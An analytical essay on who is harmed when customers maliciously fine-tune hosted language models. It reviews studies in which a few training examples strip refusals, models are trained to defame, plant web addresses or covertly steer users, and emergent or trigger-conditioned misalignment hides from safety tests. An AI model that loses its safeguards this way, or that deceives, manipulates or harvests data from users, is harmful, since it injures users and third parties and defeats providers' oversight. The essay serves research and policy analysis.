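A customer arguably damages the usage policy by doing what it forbids. Researchers have plenty of evidence that fine-tuned models will produce forbidden material. In one test, *SafeTuneBed* uses an AI judge to rate answers from 1 to 5 against a rubric drawn from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. A high rating means that the answer is the sort of thing those companies prohibit, but the researchers call the rating a "harmfulness score", which equates breaking the rules with doing harm.

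The provider can be wronged without being harmed when no output leaves the customer's hands, as when the fraudster in the bank example trains the model and never uses it. That customer has broken a promise to the provider, and breaking a promise can wrong someone even when it leaves nobody worse off. But it is hard to name anything the provider has lost. It still has its fee, its base model and its rules, which still bind everyone else.

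One reply is that the customer is like a trespasser. Someone who sleeps in your garden while you are away and leaves no trace has still violated your right to decide who uses it, and English law lets a landowner sue for trespass without showing any damage. A provider has a similar interest in deciding what its machines do. I think this reply shows that the provider has a complaint. Anyone who makes it also concedes the point about harm, since the example depends on the garden being unchanged.

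Another reply is that the model creates a risk, because the customer could start using it tomorrow. That risk gives the provider a good reason to forbid such models and delete the ones it finds. But a risk that never materialises harms no one, except through what people spend guarding against it. The provider's spending on checks is the most convincing harm in this case, though a single secret breach adds almost nothing to it, because the provider would run the same checks even if this customer had followed the rules.

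Other people can be harmed even when "no output leaves the customer's hands". A customer who reads instructions for a crime and then follows them can injure others without showing the text to anyone, and the victim is then whoever suffered the crime.

Researchers also break safeguards regularly, as Souly and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. If every model without working refusals counted as a harm to the provider, these researchers' models would too, even though their results help providers protect themselves.

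### Reputation, legal standing and the service

A provider's reputation, legal standing and service matter far more to it than whether one copy of its model refuses harmful requests, but a customer can't usually damage them in private. The provider's reputation suffers only if somebody sees a bad answer, learns whose model produced it and blames the provider more than the customer. People who use a customer's product often don't know which company's model it runs on. When they find out, the damage could be serious, because a business choosing between providers may not care which customer trained the model.

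Huang and colleagues warn of "downgraded service quality" but give no example of a provider that lost business this way. Published research may damage a provider's reputation more than a secretive abuser does, since the public learns from it that the safeguards were removed for twenty cents. That is a loss to the provider, although the information is true.

Damage to legal standing would mean lawsuits, fines or orders from a regulator. The defence papers rely largely on one another for this harm. *Surgery* cites *SafeGrad*, among others, for the claim that providers face legal liability. *SafeGrad* cites work by Reuel and colleagues on open problems in AI governance, and says only that a failure "could" expose the provider to liability. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* states the liability as a fact without a citation. Huang and colleagues mention SB-1047, a California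 bill on the safety of large AI models, as the kind of regulation that would make framing a provider worthwhile, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Other laws may still apply, and whether the provider is liable is a question for lawyers. These papers offer very little evidence that providers have already suffered legal harm.

The most drastic harm to the service would be closure by a regulator or a frightened provider. Huang and colleagues say that fine-tuning services "may be permanently shut down" for legal and governance reasons. OpenAI is closing its service, but it gave a commercial reason, so the closure does not confirm their prediction.

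Slower damage to the provider is more plausible. Researchers have shown that harmful training data can get past providers' checks, and each such finding gives providers a reason to make the checks stricter. Stricter checks make the service worse to use. At the error rate Huang and colleagues measured, a filter would reject about 36 lines from a file of 1,000 harmless ones.

Huang and colleagues describe a harsher group of proposed defences, which prepare the base model so that harmful fine-tuning ruins its general abilities. After harmful fine-tuning, the model would answer even a simple sum with an error message. This is meant to leave a hostile customer with nothing useful, but a retailer with a few abusive transcripts in its archive might also end up with a broken chatbot, and the provider would have to deal with a customer who had paid for it.

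### Would a customer really frame the provider?

The scenario in which a customer frames the provider matters because it is the only one in which the customer sets out to hurt the provider and nobody else. A rival company or someone hoping for a settlement might want to do this. Huang and colleagues suggest that the same motive might lead people to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model so they can blame its publisher, or lead an anonymous publisher to plant a backdoor in a model to embarrass a large company that uses it. They describe all of these as possibilities and do not report that anyone has done them.

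The obvious objection is that the customer asked for the output. If the provider kept its records of the training file and the requests, it can show who wanted the model to misbehave. Huang and colleagues treat hosting as the reason a provider cannot deny responsibility, but hosting also gives the provider evidence to defend itself. The publisher of an open-weight model would find it harder to defend itself because, as Huang and colleagues point out, someone could take a model that was already unsafe and claim to have made it from the publisher's release.

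A framer could answer by pretending to be careless. The file in Huang and colleagues' threat model is mostly ordinary data with some harmful examples mixed in, which is what a retailer with a messy archive might upload. The framer could then feign shock and complain that the provider had sold it an unsafe chatbot. The provider's records would show that the harmful examples came from the customer, but not why. This seems to me the most plausible version of the plot, because it relies on the provider's difficulty in judging intent. It would work even better if an accomplice posing as an ordinary user made the complaint.

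The records might also come too late to help. A newspaper could print the answer on Monday, and the provider might need until Friday to find the file and explain it. Some of the clients who left in the meantime would not return. The provider could lose money this way even if it were not liable for anything.

Still, someone trying to frame the provider has a practical problem. Evidence that would persuade a court or a newspaper has to be plainly harmful, and the provider's screening is best at catching plainly harmful training data. Huang and colleagues concede that one way of getting past the checks produces answers that would be useless as evidence in a lawsuit against the provider.

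A customer trying to frame the provider also needs a complaint that sounds serious. Few judges would be impressed by a complaint that the model produced the abuse the customer had trained it to produce. Even a customer who hid the training would have to explain how the abuse had harmed anyone, and if only the customer had read it, it would have harmed no one. The accusation would be more likely to succeed if the customer sent the model's answers to strangers and let some of them get hurt.

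## The view that the people reached by the outputs are the victims

According to the misuse view, the victims of a malicious customer are the people whom the customer defrauds, defames, attacks or misleads with the model's help, even if the provider is harmed too. Providers train models to refuse certain requests because the answers could hurt people. On this view, refusals and the matching rules in the usage policy exist to prevent that harm. A pharmacist who locks up dangerous medicines can fairly complain when someone breaks the lock, but the lock is there to prevent poisonings.

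This view easily explains two cases that are awkward if the provider is the victim. On this view, the retired teacher who lost £4,000 is the victim wherever the customer ran the model, and when a customer trains a fraudulent model but never uses it, the customer has broken the rules but there is no victim.

The misuse view fits other rules less well. A refusal to discuss methods of self-harm protects the person who is asking, and a ban on sexual stories may mostly protect the provider's reputation, since a customer can break the ban without hurting any reader. People who hold the misuse view can accept this, because they only claim to identify the victim in cases where there is one.

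### From an altered model to an injured person

Four things have to happen before a customer's fine-tuning injures an outsider:

1. The training alters the model so that it stops refusing.
2. The altered model gives a harmful answer.
3. Somebody uses the answer, by sending it, publishing it or acting on it.
4. That use injures someone.

The attack can fail at any step. In the bank example, the model might write a clumsy message, a spam filter might stop it, or the teacher might ring her bank before paying.

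The harmful score stops at the second step. It is tempting to assume that if the score rises fiftyfold, injuries will too, but for a fraud by email the number of victims depends on something else:

people hurt = people the customer reaches × share of them whom the message injures

Suppose the customer gets one usable scam message out of the model and sends it to 20,000 people. If one in 10,000 pays, two people lose money. With fifty usable messages and the same 20,000 addresses, about two people still lose money, unless the extra messages are more convincing. Whether the model answers matters much more when the customer needs a fresh answer for every target, as with a chatbot that poses as the bank and talks to each person in turn. A refusal halfway through such a conversation could keep that person from losing their savings.

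Researchers tend to describe these attacks in terms of the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists five aims an attacker may have: making a hidden behaviour appear on cue, keeping the model's ordinary performance intact, making the change survive later training, shifting what the model refuses, and spreading the behaviour to other languages, tasks and models. All five concern the model, and the list omits the money, revenge and influence that a malicious customer presumably wants.

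### Ten examples and 330 requests

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model altered by fine-tuning would give harmful answers. They used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, in five passes, for less than $0.20. They then sent the model 330 harmful requests that were not in the training file, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 against the prohibited-use policies, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

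Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of the 330 answers got a 5. After fine-tuning on ten examples, 88.8% did, and using 100 examples raised this only to 91.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, a Meta model that already had safety training, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and 80% with 100. The fine-tuned models also kept their ordinary abilities, so they could still be useful to a fraudster.

This is convincing evidence that a few examples could remove the refusals of these two models, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone would be hurt. Like the judge in *SafeTuneBed*, GPT-4 checked answers against company policy, which prohibited political campaigning even for an honest council candidate. Qi and colleagues call their assessment of harm "somewhat conceptual" and say it looks for inappropriate content without considering how large the harm would be. A fraudulent letter that nobody would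 believe could therefore get the same rating as one that would fool a bank manager. They leave the realism and practicality of the harms to future work.

Qi and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models sometimes supplied what looked like real links to malicious websites, a sign that some answers would work in the real world. They kept their requests and the answers private partly for that reason.

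They also fine-tuned the models on harmless data, and the models still refused harmful requests less often. On one public collection of instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. The effect was consistently greater for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories. The first three are mostly ways of hurting other people. Because harmless data can weaken refusals, the person who misuses a model need not be the customer who trained it. A careless retailer could use such a model in its shop's chatbot, and a fraudster could get the chatbot to write scam letters.

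### What GPT-4 learned to do, and to whom

Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service with its screening of training files switched on. They trained GPT-4 for particular harmful tasks, not just to refuse less, so it is easier to say who would have been harmed.

| What the model learned to do | What happened in the test | Who would be hurt if a customer used it |
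|---|---|---|
| Answer harmful requests in general | Harmful answers to 80.8% of 520 requests, against 0.8% before | Whoever the customer went on to attack |
| Disparage a public figure, Hillary Clinton | 20 negative answers to 20 questions about her after 30 training examples, against 1 before | Clinton, the people who asked about her and perhaps other voters |
| Endorse conspiracy theories | Truthful open-ended answers on new topics fell from 100% to 60%, or to 6.6% when the question used the wording from training | People who believed the answers, and anyone the theories accused |
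| Give out private email addresses | 10 correct addresses for 20 AI researchers | The owners of the addresses |
| Put a planted web address into computer code | The address appeared in 3 of 4 attempts | Programmers who copied the code, and people who used their software |

Pelrine and colleagues draw a similar distinction. When the model answers harmful requests or reveals addresses, the malicious customer talks to it directly and gets something to use against others. When it spreads false claims or plants web addresses, the target is the downstream user. The harm can also spread beyond users, because a voter who reads an invented accusation may repeat it and damage Clinton's reputation among people who have never used the product.

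All five demonstrations end when the model gives its answer. Nobody sent the claims about Clinton to a voter, and the planted web address was a placeholder that did no damage.

Some of the results are also weaker than they look. The 80.8% figure came from requests that Pelrine and colleagues had worded in a particular way, and when they asked the same model plainly, only 3.5% of its answers were harmful. A shopper using this model in an online store would probably notice nothing wrong, but a customer who knew the wording would get harmful answers much more often. So this model is much more dangerous to the customer's targets than to the customer's own users.

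Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 63.7% of the requests when they used the same kind of wording. Qi and colleagues had measured 1.8% on their own requests. The two tests are not directly comparable, but they show how much the damage people attribute to fine-tuning depends on the requests tested. Someone who already had a wording that worked on the ordinary GPT-3.5 gained far less from fine-tuning it than the jump from 1.8% to 88.8% suggests.

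Pelrine and colleagues describe the result of the Clinton experiment as misinformation, but in the test with 20 questions another copy of GPT-4 rated the answers only as positive, neutral or negative. A negative answer about a politician can be true. The example they print mixes real controversies with sweeping judgements about Clinton's character, and is more like a hostile opinion piece than a single checkable lie. The experiment shows that a customer can build a biased chatbot and let people think it is neutral. Whether it also shows defamation depends on what the individual answers said.

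Of the ten correct email addresses, eight were combinations of a name and an employer's domain that anyone might have guessed. The other two are a small but real leak, and their owners would suffer more than annoyance only if somebody used the addresses for something worse.

### Tests on newer models

OpenAI scheduled the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that Qi and colleagues fine-tuned to shut down on 13 September 2024, and the version of GPT-4 that Pelrine and colleagues used to shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI's checks were changing too. Qi and colleagues told the company about their results before publishing, and Pelrine and colleagues found that its filter was already blocking a data set that another team had used to weaken a model's refusals. The percentages from 2023 therefore can't be taken as the failure rate of a service that is open today.

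Later work suggests that the underlying weakness has persisted in different forms. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers GPT-4o mini, a more recent OpenAI model. After fine-tuning, it still refused harmful requests more often than the open models in the study did, but when it did answer, its language could be more toxic than before. One copy, fine-tuned on an ordinary public collection of instructions, produced a death threat against someone who might vote and an obscene personal insult. The researchers saw nothing like this from the base model and conclude that counting refusals is not enough to assess safety. Such outputs are important to the misuse view because a threat can hurt the person who reads it without any further step.

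Another line of research concerns "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Microsoft offers Llama 3.3 for fine-tuning, but the experiment did not use a hosted service, so it did not test whether a provider's checks would have stopped the job.

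If narrow training also causes wider misbehaviour in commercial services, a malicious customer could hurt people it had no interest in hurting. A model trained to push bad investments on pensioners might also give a teenager dangerous advice about something else. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread so widely. The paper's benchmark compares each fine-tuned model with its base model and with a copy trained on similar harmless data. This is sensible, because a fine-tuned model's score includes any faults the base model already had.

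When Li and colleagues ran a range of attacks on newer models under the same conditions, success varied widely between models and did not rise or fall steadily with size. Some attacks that edit a model's weights directly had worked on earlier models but did not work on modern open ones. A provider therefore has to test its own current models, since results from other people's older ones are a poor guide.

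### From an answer to an achievement

None of these experiments shows what a person can do with the answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, come closer with a randomized trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five biology tasks, which together modelled a procedure that a malicious person might want to learn. Hong and colleagues assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

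The main measure was completion of the three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI models achieved (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be chance. The models had done very well on written tests of biological knowledge, but they often gave participants wrong details, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Heavier users of the models did no better than lighter users, at least on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check.

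The models did give some help. Participants who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was also too small for its purpose. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

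The participants used commercial models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the separate safety filters switched off. Hong and colleagues describe no fine-tuning, so they tested whether people can use a model's answers but not whether a model altered by a malicious customer would have helped more. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and users will both improve.

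In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company has published, as an adversary might, and then measured the harm it could do. OpenAI had already filtered hazardous biological material out of much of the training data. Such filtering can still help after fine-tuning removes a model's refusals. Researchers described by Stanford HAI believed that fine-tuning mainly exposes what a model already knows. If so, filtering that material out should leave less for fine-tuning to expose.

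The laboratory result is a poor guide to fraud or defamation. A novice in a laboratory needs steady hands, the right materials and weeks of practice, none of which the model can supply. But a model can write a fraudster's message or a defamatory paragraph about a neighbour, and the user then needs only a list of addresses or somewhere to post it. Pelrine and colleagues cite earlier research in which a language model wrote more compelling disinformation than real people did in their tweets. Compelling text can still fail to change anyone's mind, but a harmful answer is plainly much closer to causing an injury here than in a laboratory.

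The misuse view is thus strongest for harms that consist of words, because the model's answer is most of what a customer needs to cause them. The harms that worry governments most, such as biological attacks, require many more steps after the answer, and there is correspondingly little evidence that fine-tuning adds to them. For every kind of harm, the strength of the view also depends on how much a customer could have done with an open-weight model.

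### Acting before anyone is hurt

Someone who runs a fine-tuning service might find this view beside the point, because the provider has to decide whether to release a customer's model before it has any readers, when its test answers are the only evidence available. If the provider waits for proof of injury, someone will already have been hurt. Pelrine and colleagues briefly make a similar argument, saying that such testing can help developers fix weaknesses "before they cause real-world harm". Victims may also never find out which model wrote the message that fooled them, so a provider that relied on complaints could wait a long time while people lost money.

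This is a good argument for screening files and testing models, and it supports the misuse view in one respect, because the provider is acting to protect people who might be hurt. But those people may never be hurt, so it would be odd to count every model that fails a refusal test as a case of harm to outsiders.

The argument also needs some estimate of how likely and how serious the injury is. If the possibility of injury alone were enough, providers would have to close their fine-tuning services, since any customer might turn out to be malicious. Honest customers bear much of the burden of caution, so they are entitled to ask how much injury it prevents.

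Some precautions take little effort. Qi and colleagues added 100 examples of safe behaviour to the 100 harmful ones in a training file, and the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. They did not thoroughly examine how such a mixture affects the quality that customers pay for.

How much caution makes sense also depends on whether the provider could stop the harm once it began. A hosted provider can switch a model off after the first credible report, which ends the fraud on that service, though somebody may already have lost money. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot do this, which is a good reason to estimate the worst case before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A hosted provider can therefore accept more risk of small, reversible losses than a publisher can. But switching the model off does nothing about instructions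 a customer has already copied, so for the rare harms that could kill many people, the provider has to rely on precautions it takes before the model first answers.

Being able to switch off a model does little good unless someone reports the misuse. Since a fraudster's requests can look like a real bank's, the first report may have to come from someone who was harmed. The teacher knows that she lost £4,000 but not that a model was involved, whereas someone who got bad advice from a chatbot at least knows which chatbot gave it.

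## The view that the customer's own users are the victims

A customer's own users are more exposed than people who get a scam email, most of whom just delete it. They chose the product, usually because they want help with something, and they expect to act on its answers. The chatbot can also ask them questions, learn about their circumstances and talk to them again next week.

A customer who wants to exploit its own users, such as a dishonest shop, needs a model that is polite, refuses indecent requests and gives good answers nearly all the time, because users would otherwise go elsewhere. The provider's safety training can therefore survive intact in a model that cheats the people who use it, whereas a fraudster who writes to strangers wants a model that refuses nothing.

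Users would struggle to notice that the customer is acting maliciously, because they cannot see the training file, the model's weights or the written instructions that the customer sends to the model with each conversation. Those who know whose model it is may trust the product because of the provider's name, as if the provider had checked the advice. The evidence for this is thin. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people's trust in a chatbot depended on the organisation behind it, but does not test whether a famous provider's name makes people trust an unfamiliar customer's product.

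### What a dishonest customer could train in

- Steering towards a product: a travel assistant recommends whichever airline pays its owner the most commission, and travellers pay more than they need to.
- Drawing out personal data: a wellbeing chatbot asks about people's health, families and income, and its owner sells the answers.
- Bad advice: a vitamin shop's assistant tells people with worrying symptoms that they don't need a doctor.
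- Unsafe code: a programming assistant leaves security holes that its owner can use later.
- Behaviour that appears only for some users: an assistant is honest with most people but cheats those who mention that they are in a hurry. This is a backdoor whose trigger is something users say about themselves, without knowing that it matters.

Most of these would look harmless to someone who read a single conversation.

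### Chatbots that collect personal details

Zhan and colleagues tested how much people would tell a chatbot whose operator wanted their details. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and at first told them only that the study was about their experience of the chatbot. After discarding careless responses they had 502 people. Each talked to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three open-weight models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3) with four sets of written instructions:

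- The benign chatbots simply chatted.
- The direct ones asked openly for personal information at every turn.
- The "user-benefits" ones answered the person's question first and then asked.
- The "reciprocal" ones also sympathised, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

Nobody fine-tuned anything in this study. The chatbots differed only in their instructions and in the model underneath.

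All three kinds of prying chatbot collected significantly more personal information than the benign ones. The direct and user-benefits chatbots collected the most, but participants showed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with direct chatbots and 19% with user-benefits ones, and some gave false names. Zhan and colleagues could check some answers against details that participants had already given Prolific, and they caught 40 people giving false details. Of those 40, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefits chatbot.

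The reciprocal chatbots collected less information, but participants trusted them about as much as the benign ones, and nobody complained of discomfort. One participant compared the experience to messaging a friend. This is probably the most useful result for a dishonest customer, because true answers from people who will come back are more valuable than a longer list that includes invented ones.

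Zhan and colleagues also tried an ordinary form that asked for personal details in return for a more personalised chat. Only 24% of the people who saw the form gave any, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a prying chatbot.

The study measured what participants disclosed, not whether it harmed them. They most often revealed their age, hobbies and country, which would usually do little harm, and the conversations stayed on the university's own machines. People may also be more open in a paid university study than on an unfamiliar website. Still, some participants revealed their income or health conditions, which a less scrupulous operator could have used against them.

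Evidence about real operators comes from custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up with written instructions, uploaded files and connections to outside services. Custom GPTs are not fine-tuned models, but their builders are in much the same position as a fine-tuning customer because they shape a model that the provider runs and other people use. Custom GPTs also appear inside ChatGPT, under OpenAI's name. Wei and Xue (2025) tested 10,000 of them between July and October 2024 for *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, which considers builders who might profit by breaking OpenAI's policies at users' expense.

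Of these, 1,568 connected to an outside service, and 738 of those sent it what users had typed. That isn't dishonest in itself, since a tool that draws diagrams has to send the request to the service that draws them. Wei and Xue then looked for GPTs that collected details they did not need. A language model flagged 18 of the 1,293 it analysed, and the researchers confirmed eight by using them. One made online CVs and asked users to choose a password, although the outside service generated its own password. People often reuse passwords, so this could have exposed their other accounts.

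Eight out of 1,293 is about 0.6%, which suggests that needless collection was rare among builders in 2024. But the figure covers only what the GPTs asked for. Once the data reached an outside service, Wei and Xue could not see whether the owner used it to answer the request or sold it. OpenAI could not guarantee how owners used the data either, because it does not check outside services' privacy practices and tells people to use only those they trust.

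### Advice with a hidden aim

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied steering towards a product in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). They asked 2,012 American ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored. They promoted the sponsored books in different ways and measured how accurately participants could identify the promoted books.

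| How the shop presented the books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

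When the chatbot hid its sales pitch, people chose sponsored books about a third less often, but still much more often than with the search page. Labels and a warning made little difference. The chatbots seldom invented facts. The tactics most closely linked to success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly, and a reader checking individual sentences would find nothing wrong with either.

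It is less clear that the participants were worse off. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the rest, and people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as willing as other participants to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. After the researchers told them what had happened, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points. Some people evidently minded being steered, even though the sponsored books were no worse on average. They may have been wronged, but showing harm requires a case where the promoted option is worse.

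*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants that were deliberately made to manipulate people. Its 233 participants considered either financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and then talked to an assistant, which in some cases had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option. In the financial problems, participants moved to a harmful option in 61% or 62% of cases after talking to a manipulative assistant, compared with 28% or 36% after talking to a neutral one (the abstract and the results give different figures). Of the people who discussed money with the simpler manipulative assistant, 86.8% called it helpful. The problems were imaginary, and people may be more careful with their own money.

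### A loan broker with a perfect safety record

This example and its numbers are invented. A broker's website has an assistant that helps people choose between two loans of £5,000. Over the full term, the cheaper loan costs £700 in interest and fees, and the more expensive one costs £1,300. The broker earns a higher commission on the more expensive loan. The broker fine-tunes a hosted model on thousands of friendly conversations. In a fifth of them, the assistant recommends the more expensive loan to someone who qualifies for the cheaper one.

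The provider sends the finished model 500 harmful requests, and the model refuses them all. If the judge makes no mistakes:

harmful score = 0 ÷ 500 = 0%

Suppose that 10,000 people who qualify for the cheaper loan use the assistant in a year, and it steers 20% of them, or 2,000 people, towards the more expensive one. With honest advice, 20% of the 2,000 would have taken the more expensive loan anyway, perhaps because they misread the terms. With the steering, 60% take it. These shares are close to those for the search page and the persuasive chatbot in the ebook experiment.

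users' loss = people steered × rise in the share taking the dearer loan × extra cost per loan

= 2,000 × (0.60 − 0.20) × £600

= £480,000

That means 800 people each lose £600. If the assistant hid its aim and worked only as well as the secretive chatbot in the ebook experiment, the rise would be 18.3 percentage points, and about 366 people would lose roughly £220,000 between them. Borrowers may take more care choosing a loan than readers take choosing a novel, which would reduce the loss further.

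The cheaper lender also loses business, although it may never have used the provider's service or the broker's assistant. The provider has lost almost nothing so far. Its safety training is intact, and it has been paid for the fine-tuning and for every conversation.

The harmful score does not detect any of this, just as it would not detect the fraudster's message in the bank's name. "This one has fixed monthly payments, which many people find easier" is true and polite, and a more expensive loan is neither violent nor hateful.

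A better test would be to describe several borrowers to the assistant and count how often it recommends the wrong loan. With a 20% steering rate, a tester who tried ten borrowers would have about an 11% chance of seeing no steering (0.8^10), and one who tried thirty would have about a 0.1% chance. This cheating is therefore easy to detect if somebody looks for it and knows which loan is better. A provider that serves thousands of businesses usually has neither the loan terms nor a reason to ask for them.

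If the assistant steered only people with a trait that one test borrower in 100 has, 100 test conversations would miss the steering about 37% of the time. The tester would also need to rule out innocent explanations, because a more expensive loan can be the right choice for someone who wants to repay early without a penalty.

### Models that look normal in tests

The broker's model passes because nobody tests it on loans. Research on emergent misalignment, where narrow training leads to misbehaviour elsewhere, also provides evidence that a fine-tuned model can behave well on a broad set of questions and badly on closely related ones.

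Betley and colleagues first reported this in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about (the unsafe-code case from the list above). The model then behaved badly far beyond coding. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing the results, but 6% of the time on the 48 questions they had preregistered. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) cites a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model.

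Bad advice has a similar effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of answers produced broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice produced slightly more than absurd advice. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. GPT-4o itself had written the wrong answers used for training. With human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent.

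Later replications have had mixed results. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models less aligned. The experimenters trained the OpenAI models through OpenAI's service and the Qwen models through Tinker, so the effect does occur on hosted services. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, where misaligned answers rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, but they found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect could depend on minor features of the training data, such as the length of the answers, and called it "considerably more brittle than prior work may imply".

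Broad misalignment is mostly a nuisance for a dishonest customer because it can expose a model trained to cheat users. If a broker's assistant recommended bank robbery, for example, the press would soon report it. This gives users only weak protection, even when the model does become broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their open models during training and found that, on average, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task before the wider misbehaviour appeared. A model can therefore write unsafe code for its users while seeming decent on every other subject.

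Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found models that misbehaved more widely only when something in the question resembled the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient. The poisonous recipes were all for fish. On general questions, the model gave no misaligned answers, and it did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness. But when someone wrote that they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the same message mentioned a road trip.

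The same pattern appeared when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt resembled a coding task, the figure was 25.0%, and for GPT-4.1 it was 43.3%. Further training on as many as 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not remove the effect. Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment therefore looks less reassuring, because they measured it on general questions.

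The cues in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments were a side effect of the data, not an attempt to cheat any particular group. The results still matter to users because they show that a good score on general questions is weak evidence of how a model treats anglers, or any other group the test leaves out. Dubiński and colleagues call their experiments small-scale and artificial. Most of the 8.7% would probably not have harmed a bored angler, who could ignore a bad suggestion.

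### Could the customer do this without fine-tuning?

Everything in the loan example could happen without fine-tuning. The broker could write "favour the more expensive loan" in the assistant's instructions, or program its website to list that loan first. Zhan and colleagues report that written instructions are already the main way to build malicious applications on language models, because they are simpler and cheaper than fine-tuning. All three experiments in which people talked to manipulative chatbots used instructions rather than fine-tuning.

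Instructions alone can make an assistant promote harmful products to its users. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) told assistants to promote three sponsors, all payday lenders, and then wrote to them as a user in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in 200 of 200 trials, and ten open models did so in 95.8% of trials. OpenAI's ordinary models did this without retraining, so there may be no refusal for fine-tuning to remove when a product is lawful but harmful.

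The comparison with ordinary software is a weaker objection to the view. In the ebook experiment, listing the sponsored books first had hardly any effect, while a persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose them. A language model therefore gives a dishonest business persuasive power that a rigged list does not. But the business gets this power from any good model, fine-tuned or not.

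Fine-tuning can still help the broker, mainly by making the deception harder to find. Wei and Xue got 98.8% of the 10,000 custom GPTs to reveal their written instructions, so a journalist or a suspicious borrower could uncover an instruction to favour the more expensive loan by asking in the right way. If the broker trains the model to favour that loan instead, there is no written instruction to reveal. The broker could show an inspector harmless instructions, and the inspector would have to test the model with many borrowers or obtain the training file. The provider has handled that file, but each line in it looks like ordinary customer service.

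Steering that is trained into a model might also be harder for users to escape than steering by instruction. In a separate test, Maier and colleagues told the assistants to favour sponsored flights that cost about twice as much as the alternative. On average, the open models recommended the sponsored flights 46.9% of the time, but the rate fell to 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. For the two OpenAI models it fell from 53.0% to zero. Few borrowers would think to ask for such a table, and a customer could train a model to slant it. Maier and colleagues tested only instructions, so their results don't show whether asking for a table would work as well against a fine-tuned model.

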